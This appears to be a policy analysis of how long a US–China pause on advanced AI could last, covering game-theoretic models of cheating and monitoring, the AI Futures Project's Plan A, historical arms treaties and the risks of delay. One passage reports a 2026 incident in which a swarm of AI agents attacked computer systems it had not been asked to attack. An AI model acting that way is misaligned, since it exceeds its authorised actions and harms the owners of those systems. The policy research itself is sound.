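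5. **Willingness to pay.** Cooperation is worth 1.5 more than a race to each country, and monitoring costs each of them 27 × m. Neither will accept an m above 1.5 / 27, or 0.0556. At that level of monitoring, the window has to be at least 6.89 months.

By month 18.9, the follower's window has shrunk to 6.89 months. After that, monitoring could still deter cheating but would cost more than cooperation is worth.

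| Month of the pause | Response window (months) | Monitoring needed (findings per month) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

By month 24 the payoff has fallen below the 1.0 that each country would get from racing.

Deterrence in this model is also weak. At the start, the cheapest monitoring that secures compliance has only a 32% chance of exposing a secret programme in time. The follower complies because a secret programme is no better for it than cooperating, even though the programme might succeed. To keep a secret advance's chance of success below 10%, the countries would need about 0.19 findings a month, roughly three and a half times the most either will pay for.

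### What moves the date

Gan doesn't present month 18.9 as a forecast. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, and the growth of computing power is Gan's assumption. The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are illustrative, and Gan says there is no evidence to guide the values placed on survival and on controlling the most powerful AI. The result that the window shrinks needs far fewer assumptions, because it holds whenever computing power keeps growing while capability stands still.

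| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is worth its cost |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Computing power doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research | 25.5 |
| The leader would win 60% of the control in a race, instead of half | 2.9 |
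| The leader could also cheat, and the follower's time to respond shrinks too | 12.4 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader but learns nothing from it | Never |

The pause in the example lasts 36 months. At month 31.8, too little time remains for a cheat to catch up before the leader restarts on schedule, so with monitoring at half the cost, the agreement effectively survives to the end.

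Matching the follower's safety research to the leader's helps by making cooperation safer. Gan's simulations suggest that it would cut the risk of catastrophe during a 36-month pause by 32%, so Gan lowers the assumed risk under cooperation from 10% to 6.8%. Gan leaves the risks of a secret advance and of an open race unchanged, as though breaking the agreement removed the benefit.

But researchers keep what they have learned after an agreement breaks, so safety research can also make breaking it less frightening. If the 32% cut applied equally to cooperation, cheating and racing, Gan's formulas would require a window of 12.6 months, and the agreement couldn't begin. Safety research therefore extends an agreement mainly if the benefit depends on staying in it, for instance because the two countries test each other's models.

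An agreement can also fail because the race is too dangerous to restart. The race carries a 40% risk of catastrophe in the main game and 80% in Gan's full simulation. At 80%, the leader would rather keep waiting than restart, even after catching the follower cheating. The follower knows this, so it has nothing to fear from getting caught. Six months of safety research lower the risk enough to make the threat to restart credible, and cooperation is then worthwhile from month 6.1 to month 10.4. In a milder simulation, where a race carries a 28% risk, the threat is credible from the start, but the countries gain so little from cooperating that the agreement lasts only until month 0.1.

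Two other assumptions are questionable. Gan treats overtaking the leader's frozen AI as decisive. In the simulation, a leader that restarted on schedule would still be the first to build AI better than top human experts. If only that milestone mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. Gan also counts the money spent on monitoring but not the risk that inspectors might learn military secrets. Other researchers think this risk is a major reason why arms control is rare, and it would grow as inspections became more intensive.

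### Could an agreement last five years?

Plan A includes a five-year pause, from 2035 to 2040, and all the dates above fall well before its end. By month 60, Gan's equations give the follower a catch-up time of only about 1.1 months, so deterrence would take eleven times as much monitoring as at the start. Even if safety research were matched and monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would stop being worthwhile around month 42.

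Plan A partly addresses this problem. In Gan's example, the follower secretly runs its normal research programme, with computing power that grows throughout the pause. Under Plan A, both countries move their chips into data centres that the other can audit, and Astral Codex Ten reports an estimate that they could trace 98.5% of existing chips. Suppose a country used the untraced 1.5% entirely for research, whereas its normal programme would use half of all its chips. By Gan's constant-speed formula, catching up would take about two and a half years. That time wouldn't shrink as factories made more chips, provided all the new ones went to audited sites.

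On the other hand, Plan A gives up the lead that allows the leader in Gan's model time to respond. The AI Futures Project wants all AI research to be public and dozens of companies to catch up with the best. If two countries have equal AI and equal computing power, any secret progress puts the cheat ahead immediately. In Gan's model, cooperation lasts until month 12.4 if a decisive lead must be worth 12 months of full-speed progress, but it never starts if six months' worth is enough. So Plan A depends heavily on both countries knowing where the chips are, with the threat to destroy a cheat's data centres as a further safeguard.

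The growth of computing power might also slow by itself. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that short-run AI progress comes from a huge wave of investment, and that a pause would probably end that investment and bring on an AI winter. To wolajacy this would be a disaster, because restarting would be difficult and never developing superintelligence would be worse than a moderate existential risk. But an AI winter would help an agreement last. If computing power doubled every two years instead of every six months, cooperation would stay worthwhile for about five years or more according to Gan's equations, given a pause that long. Governments could get the same effect by limiting chip production, though this would raise the opportunity cost, because the same chips run the AI that people are still allowed to use.

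A pause may not need to last five years to remove most of the risk. In Gan's simulation, an all-out race carries an 80% chance of catastrophe. A mutual pause of one year lowers this to 27%, two years to 7%, three to 2.3% and four to 1.5%. The fourth year lowers the risk by less than one percentage point, while the losses from waiting keep growing, so at some point a government is right to want to restart. These figures assume that the first country to finish also removes the danger from the other country's AI. If it doesn't, and the follower keeps doing less safety research, a two-year pause leaves a 79% risk.

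### When is a halt in a country's own interest?

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) show in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* that whether a country would be better off racing, whatever the others did, depends on how bad losing control of a superintelligence would be. Critics of a moratorium often say that every country would be better off racing regardless.

In their model, two states each choose to race or pause. If a state that races builds superintelligence first, there is a 15% chance that nobody can control it. If a state that pauses gets there first, there is no such risk. Winning safely is worth 1. Losing to a safe rival is worth 1 − W, where W is the winner's advantage, and losing control costs both states C. A state should pause, provided its rival does too, if

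C ≥ (W / 0.15) × (1 − exp(−0.15 / σ)) × q − 1

where σ measures uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence and q is the rival's chance of winning if both make the same choice. A similar formula gives the much higher cost at which a state should pause even though its rival is racing. The table applies both formulas to two equally capable states.

| Situation | Both race if C is below | Both pause, whatever the other does, if C is above |
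|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, low uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.1) | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, more uncertainty (W = 1, σ = 0.2) | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Smaller winner's advantage (W = 0.7, σ = 0.1) | 0.8 | 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, each state wants to pause if it trusts the other to pause too, and to race if it doesn't. When the states are unequal, the stronger one may pause while the weaker one races to overtake it. If the stronger state has an 88% chance of winning and the winner takes all, this happens when C is between about 1.4 and 3.6.

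The lower thresholds are easy to meet for anyone who thinks losing control could mean extinction, since extinction is surely more than 1.6 times as bad as winning is good. So the critics' claim that racing is always in a state's interest is too strong. But the model may overstate the benefits of pausing, because it assumes that a pause makes the superintelligence that follows completely safe.

Roussel and colleagues treat the choice as one that states make only once. They expect that in a longer game, pausing would be rational only until the extra safety from waiting was worth less than getting ahead of the rival. Several of the model's quantities could also drift in the wrong direction during a halt:

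- As theorists worked out how to build superintelligence, σ would fall. In the winner-takes-all case, going from 0.2 to 0.1 doubles the lower threshold from 0.8 to 1.6.
- New military uses for AI would raise W.
- More countries would become able to compete, which Roussel and colleagues expect to leave less room for a stable halt.
- Safety research would make racing less dangerous. If the risk fell from 15% to 5%, the lower threshold would rise from 1.6 to 2.9.

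Leaders also respond to domestic politics. Roussel and colleagues point out that American presidents face elections every four years, so a party may prefer a quick gain to a long-term benefit for the country. They also suspect that a halt is more stable when neither side knows exactly who is ahead. If so, inspections would build trust but could also make the halt less stable by showing the weaker country how little it needed to catch up.

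They think governments increasingly see losing control of AI as harmful, and cite public letters, polls, new AI safety institutes and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. Donald Trump revoked that order when he returned to office in January 2025. Fear of AI has since risen again in Washington, but a treaty meant to last decades would have to survive many such reversals.

### AI that people already rely on

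Cappelen and colleagues describe another problem, which they call point of no return dynamics. The more widely businesses use AI, the harder it is to remove. A hospital that has replaced its record-keeping staff, for example, can't simply go back to the old system, because the people who knew how to run it have left. Rapid automation might increase public support for a ban, but it would also make the ban harder to carry out. Cappelen and colleagues are unsure which effect is stronger.

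The argument applies mainly to withdrawing AI, because a halt on new development lets people keep what they have. But a limit on training compute has to fall as algorithms improve, and each reduction could stop businesses from retraining systems they rely on. A government that found the treaty easy to sign might therefore find it very hard to accept in its tenth year.

Sharing the benefits of AI can deepen this dependence. In Plan A, AI takes over most office work, and every citizen receives a payment tied to the amount of computing power. The payment starts at $25,000 a year in 2033 and reaches $1.6 million in 2035, after adjusting for falling prices. People with such an income would have good reason to support the agreement that provides it, but also to demand more chips. In Gan's model, more chips leave each country less time to respond to cheating.

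### What pulls the other way

Shared fear is the most direct check on the growing temptation to break an agreement. It outweighs the temptation as long as both governments believe that losing control would be much worse than winning would be good. Fear in only one government isn't enough, as the case of the cautious leader and the racing follower shows. The two governments also have to trust each other, unless each is frightened enough to stop even if the other doesn't.

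A warning incident can create that fear quickly. Amodei thought a pause made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He changed his mind partly because of an incident in 2026 in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked computer systems they hadn't been asked to attack. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

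The effect of an incident probably fades within a few years, while the benefits given up by halting keep growing. A successful halt also makes new, more serious incidents less likely, since nobody is building stronger systems. Governments could make the effect last longer by using the first months after an incident to make commitments that are hard to undo, such as paying for ten years of inspections in advance. Regular public tests of existing models would also help by reminding people what those models can do when their safeguards fail.

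Access to existing AI lowers the opportunity cost of keeping the agreement. In the example at the start of this section, if permitted AI raised growth to 4% and only the last percentage point required stronger models, the loss in the twentieth year would be 21% instead of 79%. Access is enough when permitted systems provide most of what people want from AI. It works better for office work and many kinds of medical research than for military power, where a small advantage over a rival may be worth a great deal.

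Plan A relies on this argument. According to Rodriguez and Cox, its slowdown would still let the economy roughly double every year. If so, voters and most companies would have little to complain about. But that growth comes from AI at the level of top human experts, so a halt at or below the level of today's models wouldn't allow it.

Sharing benefits with other countries helps keep them in an agreement if they would lose those benefits by leaving and couldn't replace them alone. Plan A offers countries outside the original deal access to the AIs, data centres on their own territory and a share of the wealth. That should be plenty for a country with no prospect of building advanced AI. The United States and China could build it themselves, so they need another reason to stay. One reason for China is that it is currently behind, and an enforced tie is better than losing. This reason would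 disappear if China came to expect to win.

Trust in verification can grow with practice, as inspectors learn their work and governments see that inspections don't harm them. Planned Obsolescence's *total research transparency would be nice* describes the aim of Plan A as letting both countries take the time they need without worrying that the other is racing ahead. In Gan's model, monitoring methods would have to improve quickly to keep up with the shrinking window. To keep total spending constant, the cost of each unit of monitoring would have to fall by about half over the first two years, and by nearly half every year towards the end of a five-year pause. Software that checks what chips are doing might improve that fast, but human inspectors won't. Slower growth in computing power would give inspectors more time, which is a good reason to negotiate limits on chip production at the same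 time as inspections.

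## How long have arms control and technology bans lasted?

The table lists thirteen restraints that governments and scientists have placed on dangerous technologies. Each lifespan runs from the date the restraint took effect until it ended or, if it still holds, until December 2026.

| Restraint | Took effect | End or present status | Years | What ended or sustained it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty | August 1923 | Expired December 1936 | 13 | Japan gave notice because it wanted a larger navy |
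| Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty | March 1970 | In force; North Korea announced its exit in 2003 | 57 | Inspections, alliances and help with civilian nuclear power |
| ABM Treaty on missile defences | October 1972 | Ended June 2002 | 30 | The United States wanted defences against smaller states |
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | July 1974 | Ended February 1975 | 0.6 | Scientists replaced it with safety rules |
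| Biological Weapons Convention | March 1975 | In force | 52 | Revulsion at the weapons and doubts about their military value |
| INF Treaty on intermediate-range missiles | June 1988 | Ended August 2019 | 31 | The United States left over a banned Russian missile |
| Montreal Protocol on ozone-depleting chemicals | January 1989 | In force | 38 | Substitutes, trade rules and payments to poorer countries |
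| START I | December 1994 | Expired December 2009 | 15 | It reached the end of its term |
| Norm against cloning people | 1997 | Holds | 29 | National bans, medical risk and weak demand |
| Chemical Weapons Convention | April 1997 | In force | 30 | Inspections, and weapons of limited use to modern armies |
| Landmine ban | March 1999 | In force, but five countries left in 2025–26 | 28 | Public pressure sustained it; those who left feared Russia |
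| New START | February 2011 | Expired February 2026 | 15 | Russia suspended it, and nobody negotiated a successor |
| Norm against heritable gene editing | December 2015 | Holds, after a known breach in 2018 | 11 | National bans and a prison sentence for the offender |

### A limit that one party outgrew

In 1921, the United States, Britain and Japan were in a battleship race that Japan could barely afford. Its navy took about a third of the government's budget. The Washington Naval Treaty capped the total tonnage of their largest warships at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain and 315,000 for Japan. France and Italy accepted smaller shares, and all five countries agreed not to start new battleships for ten years, with a few exceptions. American codebreakers had read Japan's diplomatic cables, so American negotiators knew how small a share Japan would accept.

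The five navies scrapped dozens of ships, and the battleship race stopped. However, the treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the navies competed to build cruisers instead. The United States and Japan also finished some surplus battleship and battlecruiser hulls as aircraft carriers, which the treaty allowed, and carriers later made battleships nearly obsolete.

A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, limited cruisers too. By then many Japanese officers resented the inferior ratio itself. An ultranationalist shot the prime minister who had accepted the London terms, and the army seized Manchuria the next year. In December 1934, Japan gave the required two years' notice that it would leave the Washington treaty. In 1937 it began building the *Yamato*, a battleship nearly twice the treaty's size limit.

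The treaty had fixed a ranking that the third-placed country resented and was determined to change. A deal that preserved an American lead in AI could cause the same resentment in China, while the US government would find it hard to accept one that let China catch up.

The nuclear treaties lasted longer. Under the ABM Treaty, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to defend their whole territory against ballistic missiles, so that each remained vulnerable to the other's retaliation. By 2001 the Soviet Union no longer existed and the United States wanted defences against countries such as North Korea, so it gave six months' notice and withdrew.

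The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and the two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles within three years. The United States says Russia began testing a banned missile in 2008, but it did not accuse Russia publicly until 2014. New Paradigms Forum's *The INF Treaty's Two Ghosts*, an American insider's account, describes a later attempt to pressure Russia, in which the Pentagon began research on a missile of the same class. The treaty permitted this research as long as nobody flight-tested or manufactured such a missile. The pressure did not persuade Russia to give up its missile. In February 2019, an opinion article in The Moscow Times (2019) described Russia as still violating the treaty and Washington as having little interest in saving it. The treaty ended that August.

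New START failed partly because of a country that had never signed it. The treaty limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each, down from 6,000 under START I. Both met the limits by the February 2018 deadline, according to the Quincy Institute, an American think tank. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in 2023, during its war in Ukraine, but said it would respect the limits.

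President Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year after the treaty expired on 5 February 2026. An American official told The Moscow Times (2026) that President Trump still wanted to limit nuclear stockpiles but hoped to include China. The Belfer Center's *Post New START* (2026) summarises the administration's view that China's build-up had made limits on two countries obsolete. Pavel Podvig, who runs a research project on Russia's nuclear forces, objected that the United States could have accepted the offer and still tried to include China. In *A New Strategic Reality* (Zubenko, 2026), the arms control expert Daryl Kimball says the treaty's expiry left the United States and Russia without binding limits on their strategic arsenals for the first time in decades. An AI deal between two leading countries would be exposed to the same problem if a third caught up.

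### A ban that one party never kept

The Biological Weapons Convention bans countries from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. The Soviet Union helped write it and joined at the start. By the time the convention took effect in 1975, the Soviet government had set up Biopreparat, an organisation that developed weapons while posing as a civilian drug and vaccine business. At its height, the wider programme employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases such as anthrax, plague and smallpox.

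In April 1979, anthrax spores leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. American officials suspected a weapons programme. The Soviet government blamed contaminated meat, and some prominent Western scientists found this plausible. The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors to investigate the leak, and it still has none.

Much better evidence arrived in October 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain. President Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992. By then, the convention had been in force for 17 years while one of its most powerful members ran the largest biological weapons programme in history. Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who also defected, later said he had believed the Americans were cheating too.

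The defection came 175 months after the convention took effect. One exposure in 175 months is a rate of about 0.006 a month. Gan's example of a pause between two countries needs a rate of at least 0.032 a month at the beginning. At 0.006 a month, the chance of exposing a secret programme within Gan's first 12-month response window would be 7%.

An AI treaty with inspections ought to do better than a biological weapons treaty without them, because large clusters of chips are easier to spot than a weapons laboratory that looks just like a vaccine laboratory. Research on algorithms is more like biological weapons work in being hard to spot, so exposing it might again depend on defectors.

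Inspections don't guarantee compliance either. The Chemical Weapons Convention has a permanent inspectorate, and in July 2023 the United States destroyed the last of members' declared stockpiles. But Syria, which joined in 2013, kept some of its weapons secret and used chemical weapons again. Inspectors verified the destruction of what Syria had declared, but they needed years more to show that the declaration was false.

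### A treaty that became easier to keep

The Montreal Protocol, which governments signed in 1987, at first only required rich countries to halve their production of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. CFCs were then used in refrigerators and spray cans. Scientists had warned since 1974 that they could destroy the ozone layer, which shields the Earth from ultraviolet light, and in 1985 British researchers reported a large seasonal hole in the layer over Antarctica.

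Several features made the Montreal Protocol easier to strengthen and harder to leave. Members restricted trade in ozone-depleting chemicals with non-members, so a country that refused to join risked losing its suppliers and customers. Poorer members got an extra ten years to comply and, from 1991, money from a dedicated fund to help replace their equipment. A two-thirds majority that included most rich and most poor members could speed up the cuts for chemicals already on the list, and the decision bound every member without new ratification.

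Industry also changed its position. DuPont, the largest producer of CFCs, announced in 1988 that it would stop making them. It had substitutes to sell, and a worldwide ban would create a market for them. As substitutes improved, members agreed to end production by 2000, then moved the date for rich countries up to 1996. Every country in the world has joined, and members have phased out about 99% of the chemicals covered by the original controls.

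Some cheating still occurred. In 2018, atmospheric scientists reported that emissions of CFC-11, one of the banned chemicals, had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell sharply after the Chinese government acted. The ozone layer could tolerate the several years that passed before anyone noticed, but a secret AI project might finish in that time.

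Companies gave up CFCs because another chemical could cool a refrigerator nearly as well. Safer AI might similarly satisfy most customers, but a government that wanted superintelligence to dominate its rivals would find it a poor substitute.

### A pause that ended on purpose

In July 1974, a group of biologists led by Paul Berg asked colleagues around the world to postpone some experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried that the experiments could create bacteria that resisted antibiotics or carried genes linked to cancer. Researchers appear to have respected the pause until the following February, when about 140 people, most of them scientists, met at Asilomar in California. They agreed to let most of the work resume under safety rules, with stricter rules for more dangerous experiments.

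The moratorium lasted seven months, yet it is the best example in the table of a successful temporary defeater. It only had to last until the scientists agreed on safety rules. Few laboratories could do the experiments, the pause covered only some of those experiments, and scientists already knew how to contain microbes. People hoping to pause AI would have to persuade many more developers, and they don't yet know how to make superintelligence safe.

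The norm against cloning people has held since 1997, when Scottish scientists announced the birth of Dolly, a cloned sheep. Many countries banned the practice and nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, although Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018. There is little demand for human cloning because parents who want a healthy child have safer options.

Some parents have more to gain from heritable gene editing, which changes an embryo's DNA in ways that later generations can inherit. In December 2015, the organisers of an international summit said that it would be irresponsible to use it until the safety problems were resolved and there was broad agreement on its use. Less than three years later, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins from edited embryos. A court sent him to prison for three years and other scientists condemned him, so the norm against it survived.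 Since 2025, though, American start-ups have raised money to research embryo editing.

The landmine ban has also survived, but the members that think they need mines most have left or suspended it. Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland all left between December 2025 and February 2026 because they feared an invasion by Russia, which had never joined. Ukraine can't complete a withdrawal under the treaty's rules while it is at war, but it declared in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty. About 160 countries remain, most of which face no comparable threat.

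How much a defection matters depends on the technology. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is one of the most successful agreements in the table, but nine countries now have nuclear weapons. Four of them either never joined the treaty or announced their withdrawal. The world has lived with that because a new nuclear state usually can't use its weapons without inviting retaliation. A ban on superintelligence could fail completely if one developer broke it.

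### What is the base rate?

A simple way to include treaties that are still running is to divide the number of endings by the total years all the restraints have been in force. This gives a constant yearly hazard, which the formula P = 1 − exp(−H) converts into a chance of ending within ten years. The table does this for three sets of cases, and its last column shows how many actually ended within ten years.

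| Cases | Endings | Years in force | Yearly hazard | Estimated chance of ending within ten years | Actually ended within ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All thirteen restraints | 6 | 349 | 1.7% | 16% | 1 of 13 |
| Five arms treaties between rival powers | 5 | 104 | 4.8% | 38% | 0 of 5 |
| Those five, plus three that failed early | 8 | 118 | 6.8% | 49% | 3 of 8 |

The five arms treaties (Washington, ABM, INF, START I and New START) are the closest precedents for a deal between the United States and China. All five ended, but none within its first ten years. Five treaties are too few for this to be reassuring. Even if each had a 45% chance of failing within ten years, there would still be a 5% chance that none did. The treaties also aren't independent, since four of them involved the same two countries.

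Survivorship makes the record look better than it is, because lists of famous treaties tend to leave out those that failed quickly. The last row adds three of them:

- The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons in late 1958. The Soviet Union resumed on 1 September 1961 and within two months had exploded the largest bomb ever built.
- In 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium programme in return for fuel and reactors. The deal collapsed in late 2002.
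- Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme under a deal that took effect in January 2016. The United States left it in May 2018.

One could just as easily choose other cases and get a different answer. The American and Russian presidents signed START II in 1993, but it never took effect, so it could be counted as lasting zero years or excluded.

These figures also measure how long treaties were legally in force, which can be longer than countries fully implemented them. New START was in force for 15 years, but inspectors visited for only nine of them, and Russia took part for only 12. When it expired, the Russian researcher Alexander Yermakov noted that nobody had fully implemented it for quite some time. The INF Treaty was in force for 31 years but, if the American account is right, Russia began testing a banned missile after about 20. At least one party to the Biological Weapons Convention,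 the Soviet Union, violated it from the day it took effect.

Larger studies of treaties are of limited help. In *Exiting Treaties* (2005), the legal scholar Laurence Helfer counted about 1,500 withdrawals from more than 5,400 multilateral treaties since 1945. Withdrawals are uncommon, but most of these treaties cover subjects such as labour standards or postal services, where leaving brings no decisive advantage. A treaty can also last without achieving much. Hoffman, Baral and colleagues combined 224 earlier evaluations in *International treaties have mostly failed to produce their intended effects* (2022). They found that treaties on trade and finance were the main exceptions, and that enforcement was the only design feature they studied that seemed to help.

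Past rates may also not apply to AI. *Stable Agreements*, a study of agreements that countries might make before advanced AI arrives, points out that the parties don't know which future they will face and may not even know what the possible futures are. The diplomats who negotiated naval limits in Washington in 1922 had the same difficulty with aircraft carriers, but they had about twenty years to learn how important carriers would be.

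### How long would an AI deal last?

The AI Futures Project's Plan A depends on a deal between the United States and China lasting from 2029 to 2040. One of the plan's co-writers estimates, with wide uncertainty, that such a deal has about a 35–40% chance of dissolving or losing much of its effect within five years. The co-writer thinks the two kinds of failure contribute about equally, which puts the chance that the deal dissolves at a bit under 20%. Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility* reports that the project's own analysis gives roughly a 48% chance of collapse or serious impairment within ten years.

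The earlier treaty example used the same 48% and assumed a constant hazard, but the two estimates together suggest that the hazard falls over time. If 37.5% of such deals fail within five years and 48% within ten, a deal that survives the first five years has a 17% chance of failing in the next five. The yearly hazard drops from 9.4% to 3.7%. If it stayed at 3.7% after that, the chance of reaching a secure state before the treaty fails in the earlier example would be 44% instead of 41%.

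An AI deal that has survived five years may still not be safe. In Gan's model the danger rises with time, because a cheat needs less and less time to catch up. The arms treaties between rivals lasted at least a decade and then ended as the balance of power changed. However, the first years could well be the most dangerous, because inspectors would be using new equipment and neither government would trust the results yet. Deals that were fragile from the start would also tend to fail early, leaving the sturdier ones.

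The project's pessimism draws on the history of arms control. Astral Codex Ten cites START I and New START, which together lasted a few decades, and the Iran deal, which barely lasted two years. The co-writer also guesses that a deal would be more likely to fail under a complete shutdown than under Plan A, because better AI could help people invent ways to stabilise the deal, but isn't confident because AI progress could also be destabilising.

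According to Friedman, the individual authors give Plan A only a 3–15% chance of happening. Multiplying that by a 52% chance that the deal, once begun, survives ten years in good condition gives a 2–8% chance of a deal that lasts a decade.

Friedman thinks the plan wrongly treats a shared fear as a bargain that both sides would want to keep. Monitoring can show whether a country has broken a rule, but it can't give the country a reason to keep accepting the rule when its leaders or its relative power change. The history supports this. Japan publicly announced its departure in 1934, and the other signatories could not persuade it to stay.

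Friedman also doubts the schedule. The plan calls for declarations and new monitoring equipment covering about 99% of the world's AI computing power, and in its scenario, this goes from early prototypes to worldwide enforcement in about three years. According to the project's own assessment, work on several of the necessary systems has not begun or is behind schedule. Countries such as Taiwan, South Korea and the Netherlands would want something in return for their help.

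Another critic objects that the deal has no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company discovers a way for AI to keep learning on the job, American regulators want to ban it, and the two presidents bargain and threaten until they agree. The members of the Montreal Protocol could vote, but a vote between two equal rivals would tie whenever they disagreed, and neither is likely to give other countries the deciding vote. A co-writer for the AI Futures Project replied that the team had debated how much structure to include and would welcome a better design, but thought that even this loose arrangement would be better than the present race.

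The plan's main protection against cheating is a threat to destroy data centres. Each country would build its new ones where the other could easily attack them, the American ones in Mongolia and the Chinese ones in Canada. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* argues that this resembles nuclear deterrence but works less well. Fear of retaliation stops a country from attacking first with nuclear weapons, but under Plan A the country that has been cheated has to attack first, and the same fear may stop it, because it would lose its own data centres in return. To prevent a quick recovery, it would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, which by then would make up much of both economies.

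There would also be less time to make that decision. Forethought calculates that computing power would grow about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves AI, about five times as fast. By 2040, an explosion that would once have taken a year could take about a day. If either government thought the other might start one, it would be tempted to start first.

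Forethought leans towards holding computing power steady at first and letting capability rise slowly through better software, because adding chips later is much easier than persuading people to destroy them. This approach would also make the deal more stable, though the resulting AIs might be harder to understand, and better software is more likely than hardware to leak to secret projects.

Most arms treaties also let members leave at short notice. Notice was six months for the ABM and INF treaties, and it is three months for the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In Gan's example, the follower needs 5.7 months to catch up after a two-year pause, so three months' notice would cover more than half of that time. *Article XV* of the proposed treaty against superintelligence from If Anyone Builds It would make a departing country hand over its large chip clusters and chipmaking equipment or permanently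 disable them. The country would still face action by the remaining members if they had credible evidence that it was working towards superintelligence. These rules would remove most of the gain from leaving, but they would also make the treaty much harder to sign, and a country as strong as the United States or China might ignore them.

Friedman would begin with narrower promises, limited inspections, concessions that either side could reverse, and laws that could survive a change of government. Scher and colleagues want a far stricter final agreement but also set out stages leading to it. Starting small gives inspectors practice and lets each side see how the other behaves, but it may be too slow if superintelligence is only a few years away.

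### What do the United States and China have now?

As of December 2026, the two countries have a dialogue, a plan for an incident channel and some general statements, but no agreement that limits the AI systems either may build.

American and Chinese officials first met to discuss AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that the two governments agreed at a summit in Beijing in May 2026 to hold a new round of AI safety talks. Former American officials told Chow that talks could also show Washington how far China's AI had advanced and where it was vulnerable.

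In September, the talks produced a proposal for a system through which the US and China would notify each other of AI incidents that threaten national security, as Lim and Kok (2026) describe in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety*. Experts saw room for cooperation on shared weaknesses such as cybersecurity, despite the rivalry and American accusations of AI theft. Roytburg (2026) points out in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that the two governments were quietly discussing guardrails while President Trump still rejected them in public.

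Trump and Xi then met in Washington for a two-day summit, which ended without a formal AI agreement (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, *Before the first AI crisis*, 2026). But over the next two days, both governments published statements that confirmed the dialogue and promised a channel for AI incidents. The statements, quoted side by side in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), are nearly identical, except that the White House version refers to "Super Intelligence", the Trump administration's name for all AI. The governments also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

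The channel was still a plan on 10 November, when Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent spoke about it in New York. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* reports that the talks would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to maintain human oversight.

This kind of channel is easy to maintain because neither side has to give anything up. The hotline between Washington and Moscow opened in 1963 and outlasted every treaty that limited the two countries' strategic arsenals. A partial ban on nuclear tests followed within months, but the first limits on those arsenals came nine years later.

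## Does delay reduce total risk if no secure state is reached?

All five of the arms treaties between rival powers ended, and an AI treaty might also end before the world reaches a secure state. If it does, a sceptic can argue that the delay achieved nothing. If developers build the same superintelligence in 2040 that they would have built in 2030, and know no more about how to control it, everybody faces the same danger ten years later.

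Trammell and Aschenbrenner discuss a model of this kind by the economist Charles Jones, in which developing a risky technology is like a round of Russian roulette. The chance of disaster is the same no matter when someone pulls the trigger, so a temporary delay doesn't reduce it. Abandoning the technology permanently would avoid the risk, so the sceptical argument applies only to delays that end.

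A participant in the AI Futures Project's online discussion of *AI 2040* attributed similar reasoning to Plan A's writers. According to this participant, they expect any treaty to fall apart eventually, so slowing down helps only if alignment research advances faster than the rest of AI research in the meantime.

Counting risk only up to a fixed date can make delay look safer than it is. Suppose the step to superintelligence carries a 30% risk of catastrophe whenever someone takes it, and other dangers add 0.5% a year until then. Postponing the step by ten years cuts the risk over the next nine years from 30% to about 4%, but it raises the total risk from 30% to about 33%.

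### When waiting pays

A small model shows what would have to change. If the world waits τ years before taking the step, the total hazard is

H(τ) = aτ + H₀ × exp((g − s)τ)

and the total risk is 1 − exp(−H). Here H₀ is the step hazard today, and a is the yearly hazard from everything else while the world waits. Safety progress shrinks the step hazard at the rate s, and an overhang makes it grow at the rate g. One more year of waiting adds a and removes about (s − g) times the current step hazard. Further delay therefore lowers total risk only while

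(s − g) × current step hazard > a

The table illustrates four versions of a ten-year delay, using invented inputs of a 30% step risk today (H₀ = 0.357) and other risks of 0.5% a year.

| What happens in ten years | Risk from the step alone | Total risk |
|---|---|---|
| No safety progress | 30% | 33% |
| Research halves the step hazard | 16% | 20% |
| Research halves it, but an overhang multiplies it by 1.5 | 23% | 27% |
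| Overhang only | 41% | 44% |

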